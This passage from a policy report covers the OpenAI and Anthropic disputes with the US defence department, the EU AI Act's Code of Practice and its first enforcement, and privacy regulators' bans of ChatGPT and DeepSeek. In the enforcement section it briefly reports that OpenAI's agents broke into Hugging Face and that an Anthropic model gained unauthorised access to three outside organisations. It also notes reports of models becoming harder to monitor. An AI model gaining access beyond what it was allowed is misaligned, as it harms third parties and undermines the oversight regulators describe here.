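| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons; no models on edge devices, such as a drone's own computer |
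| Control after delivery | None over models on the department's systems | OpenAI runs the safety software in the cloud and can update its classifiers |

OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused. If mass surveillance is already illegal, as Parnell said, a contract can prohibit it and still allow all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted its prohibition to apply even where the law allowed the surveillance. How far OpenAI's limits go beyond the law depends on how the contract defines the prohibited uses and who decides whether a particular use is prohibited.

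OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said running its own classifiers would let it independently verify that nobody crossed its limits. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce its usage policy there. This is awkward for the government, which had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. OpenAI's arrangement seems to give the supplier more control over a working system. The department may have accepted this because OpenAI had agreed to the principle of all lawful uses.

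OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. In an internal memo that The Information published, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Both companies were defending decisions they had just made, so neither claim is reliable evidence of how the safeguards work in practice.

#### Whether OpenAI weakened Anthropic's position

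Competition had weakened Anthropic's position before OpenAI announced its deal. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth said he had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those vendors were the department's outside option, which became more credible when OpenAI signed. OpenAI's announcement came too late to influence Amodei's refusal, although the two companies' talks with the department probably overlapped.

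But the department still wanted Claude. On March 4, five days after OpenAI's announcement and a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Trump and Hegseth had also allowed up to six months to phase Claude out, which suggests the military could not replace it quickly.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to all AI companies and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. The request could have given Anthropic a way to settle. It would also have made OpenAI's compromise the industry standard, leaving any company that wanted stricter limits to explain why it would not accept the same terms.

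### Two courts, two readings of the same dispute

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws behind the designation go to different courts. Lin heard the case under section 3252 of the defence statutes, along with the challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's February orders. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on procurement security, and in April refused to suspend that designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in buying AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

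#### The California ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

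She thought the stated fear of sabotage was a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same technology he was about to call dangerous. Michael had written his "very close" email two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat in a memo. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, after evidence showed that the company had no access to deployed models. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivery.

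Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

#### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

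The law in this case, Section 4713, is broader because it refers to "any person", not an adversary, who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. That makes it easier to treat a disclosed restriction as a risk. But Lin's ruling gives reasons to doubt how serious the incidents were. In the one refusal she examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the department that he did not object to the overseas operation.

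The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. For years Anthropic had called for limits on AI, and the department had kept working with it until the company refused a contract term. Katsas also found that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process.

The courts disagreed about retaliation, and the breadth of the department's response is better evidence on that question than its timing. The timing is consistent with either ruling, because the department had tolerated both Anthropic's advocacy and its restrictions for years, and on February 26 Amodei refused the new term and criticised it in the same public statement. A contract dispute can explain why the military stopped using Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop its contractors from using Claude for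 unrelated work. Lin relied partly on that ban, and it makes her finding of retaliation more persuasive, at least for the February orders.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), she concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not reach the free-speech question. The Clearinghouse says she differed from the majority on the definition of "supply chain risk". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

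#### After the ruling

The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers, since they also build restrictions into their models. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor might do so even for work that the designation does not cover.

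On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court agrees, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

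## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

In most of the American cases, officials bargained without a law requiring developers to do anything before a launch, but the European Union began with one. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, so the bargaining has been about how companies show that they comply. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice that offers one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused to sign.

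### What a signature is worth

The Act states providers' duties in general terms. For example, it requires a provider to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law but does not specify what the policy should contain. The code supplies the practical detail but is not binding, as the European Parliament's research service explains (EPRS, 2025).

A company that doesn't sign the code must comply with the AI Act by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. Non-signatories have to show that their own methods work equally well, which takes "extensive effort" according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). They can also expect more requests for information from the Commission. When setting a fine under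 the Act, the Commission must take into account the company's commitments under the code.

Signing the code gives a company an easier compliance process but no immunity from enforcement. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the chairs who drafted the safety chapter, wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Some descriptions overstate the legal protection, including one by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which calls it a presumption of conformity. Such a presumption means that regulators will assume a company complies, and the Act reserves it for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write separately.

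The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Meta's revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $225 billion and its maximum fine about $6.8 billion. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence, but even a small fraction of it would exceed what most companies spend on compliance.

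The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the intervening year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. An amendment in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

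### Which models the safety chapter covers

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers. The transparency chapter includes a standard form that providers use to document their models. The third and longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities.

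The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Engineers often estimate this number as six times the model's parameter count times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold should not be classified as having systemic risk.

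The chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about five to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. If the Commission doesn't, companies well behind the frontier will face rules designed for the leaders, which would raise the costs of the leaders' rivals even if nobody lobbied for that result. The code does simplify compliance for small and medium-sized companies, including by exempting them from some reporting.

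The AI Act gives open models less relief than the White House's August framework, which reportedly exempts them altogether. The Act excuses providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). A frontier developer therefore can't avoid the Act's safety duties by releasing the weights.

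### Duties before and after release

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, a general plan for managing the risks of its models. The framework sets out levels of risk, the safeguards each level requires, and the point at which the company would consider a risk unacceptable. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

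Signatories must describe in the framework whether input from outsiders, "including governments", affects their decisions to develop or release a model, and by what process. This requirement has become more interesting since June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both coordinated launches with American officials, signed this chapter, so the AI Office should be able to read their accounts of how officials' requests affect their decisions.

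Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, every signatory must cover four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company then describes the model, the assessment and the safeguards in a model report for the AI Office.

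The company must also bring in independent outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives a company in a hurry a reason not to search very hard.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch |
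| Give the AI Office the full framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Complete the risk assessment | Before launch |
| Submit the model report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| Review the framework | At least every 12 months after launch |
| Report a serious incident | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A developer that notifies the Commission five weeks before a launch has only three weeks to confirm its framework, because the two-week deadline comes first. These deadlines apply to paperwork. The chapter does not set aside time for the AI Office to test the model, and the office does not have to approve the report, which a company can submit on the day of the launch. In that respect, the code delays a release less than the American order's window of up to 30 days, although it involves far more documentation.

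After the launch, the company keeps monitoring the model and gives independent researchers access to it. The deadline for reporting a serious incident involving the model is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. The chairs specified that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so that companies would have less reason to stay quiet.

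The weakest part of the arrangement is that each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* emphasises that companies must set this standard in advance and then stay within it. This makes it harder for a company to loosen its standard when a profitable model fails to meet it. A company can still choose a lenient standard at the start, although it must justify its choice to the AI Office.

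### Lobbying over the drafts

The Commission chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part. Work began in September 2024. The Act called for a finished code by May 2, 2025, but the experts missed that date by more than two months.

Model providers such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence in politics, argued in April 2025 that this gave the largest technology companies a structural advantage. There was a legitimate reason for the workshops, since the providers know how they train and test their models and would have to carry out the measures, but the chairs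 also heard the companies' objections at greater length than anyone else's.

Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. On June 30, ten days before publication, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and shown the latest version of the text only to them. Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, a group that wants strict enforcement of the code. They were arguing for a stronger text, so their account is not neutral, but it is specific enough that the Commission could have refuted it if it were false.

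#### What changed between drafts

The published drafts are better evidence of the companies' influence on the code than the workshops and meetings, which do not prove that the companies changed it. The drafts at least show which provisions changed and in whose favour.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. The final code has 12, ten of them in the safety chapter, and the Future of Life Institute lists them all. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments. For example, the third draft had a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, which the final safety chapter covers under a measure on healthy risk culture. Outside assessment, also a separate commitment in the draft, became part of the rules on evaluation.

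Earlier drafts of the Code included key performance indicators, which outsiders could have measured companies against. The chairs removed them from the third draft, told participants not to expect them back, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Reports to the AI Office may be more informative than indicators, but the public can't read most of them.

The second change was to the copyright measures. Under the third draft, companies would make reasonable efforts to find out whether data they obtained from others had been collected by crawlers that respected website owners' instructions. The final code drops this measure and deals mainly with companies' own crawling, so a developer that buys or downloads a large dataset has less to check.

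Both changes made the code easier for companies to follow. They could have resulted from the companies' lobbying, or the chairs may have concluded on their own that the indicators were unworkable and the data check went beyond the Act. The chairs say they took feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and made "difficult trade-offs". Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the companies' private comments, the version they saw in June and the final text. No public set of documents allows that comparison.

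The evidence that the companies had bargaining power is stronger than the evidence that they used it on a particular clause. A voluntary code that the leading developers ignored would have embarrassed the Commission, and Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials had made signatures the measure of the code's success. This let companies push for weaker terms by threatening not to sign. The Commission had an alternative, because the Act allows it to impose common rules if a code is not ready or not adequate. But writing those rules would have taken time, and companies could have blamed the Commission for the uncertainty in the meantime.

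### Full signature, one chapter or refusal

The companies gave different reasons for their choices, and several of the signatories had complaints too.

| Company | Choice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole code | The code helps show compliance, and Europeans should have capable and secure models |
| Anthropic | Whole code | The code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
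| Google | Whole code | Europeans should have access to first-rate AI tools, despite worries about copyright, slower approvals and trade secrets |
| Microsoft | Whole code | The company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry |
| Mistral | Whole code | It gave less public explanation, and had supported a call to delay the Act |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | It supports AI safety, but considers the other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules overreach |
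| Meta | None | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the Act |

The safety chapter added more detail and firmer deadlines, but no new way of working, for companies that already had a written safety policy and published reports on their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had such policies before the code existed. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that by July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI was publicly matching its existing practices to the code. OpenAI had also asked California to accept the code as a way of complying with state rules, which might let it use the same paperwork in both places.

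Google signed the code despite objecting to parts of it, so it evidently thought that refusing would be worse for it than accepting the provisions it disliked. Anthropic's signature is less informative because Anthropic said it agreed with the code.

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that its measures went far beyond the Act (Hello Partner, *Meta Refuses to Sign EU AI Code of Practice in Shocking Statement*). He also predicted that the code would hinder the development of advanced models in Europe (The Brussels Times, *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*).

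The objection about scope has some merit. Signatories commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, while the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. But the code is voluntary and the Act permits other ways to comply, so a measure that goes too far binds only the companies that sign. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to understand, because a company that refuses the code gives up the one method of compliance that the Commission has already called adequate.

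The timing also suggests that Meta's refusal was about more than the final wording. Nemitz and Oueslati note that Meta announced in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it would not sign. They think American companies withheld their signatures to show support for a US government that was increasingly hostile to European digital rules. That is plausible, though Meta could also have disliked the early drafts and found that the later ones had not improved enough.

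xAI's choice helps to narrow down the explanations. It showed that a company could accept the safety chapter and reject the copyright rules, so copyright alone can't explain why Meta signed nothing. One possible reason is that Meta then released the weights of its main models, and a developer has trouble monitoring or correcting a model that runs on other people's computers. That reason became weaker in April 2026, when Meta released the first version of its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights, but Meta still has not signed.

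Not counting xAI, the Commission's list of signatories shrank from 28 companies and organisations in April 2026 to 21 by September. Eight small signatories had gone and one had joined. No frontier developer left, and none of the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, has ever been on the list.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and fine companies. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traces these powers to four articles of the Act. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). This power gives it direct control over market access, but the Commission has not yet used it against a general-purpose model.

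The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted 100 for the AI safety unit and 200 for carrying out the Act as a whole. With so few staff, the office has to choose its cases carefully. It also benefits when most developers submit similar documents on a similar schedule, which is another reason the Commission wanted signatures.

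#### The first requests

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August 24 as very cooperative.

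Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission put questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

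Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said some providers had received no request about safety because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. This may be the lighter scrutiny promised in the code. Signatories have more opportunities for such contact because they have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, where they can discuss how the code applies. But Virkkunen did not say that the providers that received no such request were signatories.

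If a company ignores a request, the Commission must send a second, stronger one, and can fine the company only if it fails to answer that too. Developers therefore have time to negotiate what they hand over, much as they did before enforcement began.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

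Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. But Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Both accounts can be true if the notification came after the post, in which case the reporting system added little to what the public already knew.

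The Act's exemption for research and testing creates a legal difficulty. Lawyers told reporters that it puts testing beyond the Act's reach, and OpenAI's agents were being used to evaluate an unreleased model when the trouble began. The Commission could reply that a company selling advanced models in Europe must keep its systems secure, and that a break-in at another organisation is no longer just a test. The code would help the Commission because its signatories promised to manage risks during development as well. However, the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so a promise that goes further than the Act is hard to enforce. Of everything in the code, this promise best fits Kaplan's complaint about scope, but it also looks more sensible after the summer's incidents.

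In November the Commission sent both companies more questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Neither company has faced a fine or lost access to the European market under the Act.

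#### The other companies

Press reports on the safety requests do not name Google, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI or Meta as recipients. When Euractiv asked Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none immediately replied. xAI still has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, and the Commission has not published a decision on whether it does.

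Meta's refusal to sign has had no visible consequences. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson warned that companies that did not sign might face increased scrutiny, but no public action against Meta's models under the AI Act has followed. Meta does not object to every voluntary code under the Act. In July 2026 it signed one on labelling AI-generated content, PPC Land reports.

The evidence so far does not show that signing brings more trouble than refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention because their models broke into other organisations' systems, and the Commission would probably have questioned them whether or not they had signed. Its treatment of signatories and non-signatories cannot yet be compared fairly, because most of its requests are confidential and enforcement began only a few months ago. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, a group of campaigners and researchers,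 including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asks the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want it to check companies' statements about themselves, on which the strictest duties now depend.

### Threats to withhold products

A developer that dislikes European rules can threaten to leave, as Sam Altman did in May 2023 while EU lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act. He told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

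Altman's threat to withdraw from the EU had little visible effect. The final Act kept duties for general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the most advanced, and OpenAI signed the whole code two years after the threat. Altman may have helped governments that already feared driving AI companies away, but his quick retraction suggested that OpenAI valued the European market more than it disliked the draft law, which made the threat less credible.

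Meta went further and withheld a product. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which could process images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it published the models that September, Meta did not license them to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta's threat was easier to carry out than OpenAI's because Meta gave these models away and lost little direct revenue by excluding the EU, while OpenAI would have lost paying customers.

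Much of the harm from the withdrawal fell on European developers, who could not lawfully build on the models. It is hard to find anything Meta gained from it. Meta's main dispute at the time was with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' posts, and the code could not settle that. A year later, Meta still considered the code too burdensome to sign. The withdrawal gave European companies that wanted looser rules an example to cite, but many of them were already asking for a delay.

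Meta's latest product to arrive late in Europe is a weaker example. Its Muse agent, which can book trips and buy things for users, opened in the United States on September 8, 2026. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on December 7, 90 days later. Britain had received it two weeks before the EU, according to Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026). The AI Act doesn't cover Britain, so it can't easily explain more than the last two weeks of the wait. Privacy law, which is similar in Britain and the EU, could explain more of it, as could the work of adding languages and local shops. Meta gave no regulatory reason for the delay and launched without signing the code.

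## Chatbots blocked and readmitted by national regulators

Privacy regulators in Europe could restrict chatbots years before the AI Act gave the European Commission a similar power. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national data protection authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so banning a company from processing their data in practice stops it from serving them. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia have since restricted chatbots under their own laws and let them return.

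### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial credit card details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in the country.

The leak prompted the inquiry, but *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four other complaints from the Garante. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT's answers were sometimes inaccurate. OpenAI also did not check whether users were at least 13, the minimum age in its own terms.

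The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to respond. Sam Altman wrote almost at once that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. Blocking one country by location was much easier than sorting users by nationality, which the US government required Anthropic to do in 2026. OpenAI emailed the Garante on April 3, and its top managers met the commissioners by video on April 5.

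On April 11 the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by April 30. The table lists each condition with OpenAI's response, as described in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data, including that of non-users | New privacy policy and help pages |
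| 2. Let people object to the use of data obtained from third parties | Online form and email address for objections and deletion requests |
| 3. Let people correct false information about themselves, or erase it if correction is impossible | Requests by form or email; research on correction continued |
| 4. Show users the notice before they register or return | Links on the home, log-in and registration pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
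| 5. Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Switched to "legitimate interest" |
| 6. Let users keep their own conversations out of training | Opt-out form |
| 7. Ask users' age and turn away those too young | Date of birth for new users; existing users declared their age |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification by May 31 | Listed options in May and chose a contractor, Yoti, in September |
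| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15, with content agreed with the Garante | A newspaper interview, notices in two newspapers, a web page and a proposed video |

OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned that day, 29 days after the order. Chan (2023) covered the return in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*.

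The changes addressed the complaint about secrecy well, but the one about training less well. Under "legitimate interest", a company can use personal data without asking permission if its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned, who can object. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to delete or retrain its existing models, so the Garante accepted notice and a right to object as the remedy for data OpenAI had collected without offering either.

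The age check was weak at first. According to The Fix's *Why ChatGPT is back in Italy*, returning users could click a green button to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. A child willing to lie could get in as easily as before. In September, OpenAI chose stricter methods. Users could show an identity document or take a selfie, from which Yoti's software would estimate their age with an average error of 1.79 years. The software could easily mistake a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old, but it would catch most younger children.

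The Garante made the least progress on accuracy. In November 2024, more than a year and a half after it let ChatGPT return, it wrote that the legal question was far from resolved. It had evidently decided not to keep the service offline over a problem that nobody knew how to fix.

The conditions applied "at least" to people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Extending a web form to other countries takes little work, and their regulators were likely to ask for one.

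### The fine and the Rome judgment

OpenAI did worst on the information campaign, which was due after the service resumed. The company arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and placed notices in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante objected strongly, and OpenAI then offered radio and television messages. The Garante doubted that these would reach enough people, especially those who had never used ChatGPT and did not know that OpenAI might hold their data.

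On November 2, 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's 2023 worldwide turnover, but did not block ChatGPT again. Of the fine, €9 million was for the failings on transparency, legal basis and age checks, €5.68 million was for the inadequate campaign, and €320,000 was for the March 2023 leak, which OpenAI had reported to another authority instead of the Garante. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

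OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine within 60 days. Instead, it called the decision "disproportionate", said the fine far exceeded its revenue in Italy, and announced an appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026.

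The court annulled the Garante's decision because it found that Ireland's regulator should have decided the case. When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority normally leads on cases affecting several countries. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on February 15, 2024, 20 days after the Garante notified OpenAI of formal proceedings. The Garante sent Ireland the accuracy complaint, which it considered a continuing violation, but kept the violations it regarded as already complete. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla found no legal basis for this distinction and held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case, since it had not yet made a final decision in February 2024.

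Colla did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, so Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) goes too far in saying that the judgment overturned the "substance" of the Garante's decision. Colla also noted that a national authority can still take urgent temporary measures when another country's regulator has the lead. The Garante could therefore block ChatGPT again in an emergency, though it would normally have to leave any fine to Ireland's regulator.

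The block was much more effective than the fine. It brought most of the changes the Garante wanted within a month, while OpenAI was losing Italian users every day. Once service resumed in Italy, OpenAI had less reason to hurry and had time to litigate.

### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek's chatbot drew millions of downloads within days in January 2025. Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer group, complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, about how the company handled personal data, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. On January 28 the Garante gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain what data it collected, why, and on what legal basis. It also asked whether the company stored the data in China.

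DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. But the Garante found that people in Italy could still reach the website and that registered users could still log in. On January 30 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data at once.

The Garante used the same article of the GDPR against DeepSeek as it had against OpenAI, but called this limitation "definitive", whereas the earlier one was temporary. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, published an incomplete privacy policy in English only, and appointed no representative in the EU. It also treated the storage of users' data in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules. The order sets no end date or conditions for a return, although the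 Garante opened an investigation and reserved the right to decide otherwise at the end of it.

Because DeepSeek had no EU establishment, it was not protected by the rule under which OpenAI's fine was later overturned, and any national authority in the EU could act against it separately.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) also began by questioning DeepSeek. The company named a representative in the country and said it intended to follow South Korean law, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*. The PIPC had found that the app was sending information to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The commission expected fixes to take a while and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on February 15.

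The PIPC reported on April 24 that DeepSeek had sent data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. One of them, ByteDance's Beijing Volcano Engine, had received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek had fixed several of the problems before the report came out.

| The PIPC's concern | DeepSeek's change |
|---|---|
| Transfer of prompts to Volcano Engine | Said it had blocked further transfers from April 10 |
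| No way to refuse the use of prompts for training | Added an opt-out on March 17 |
| No age check, although DeepSeek claimed not to collect data from children under 14 | Added one during the inspection |
| Privacy policy only in Chinese and English, without required details on deletion and security | Published a Korean version on April 28 |
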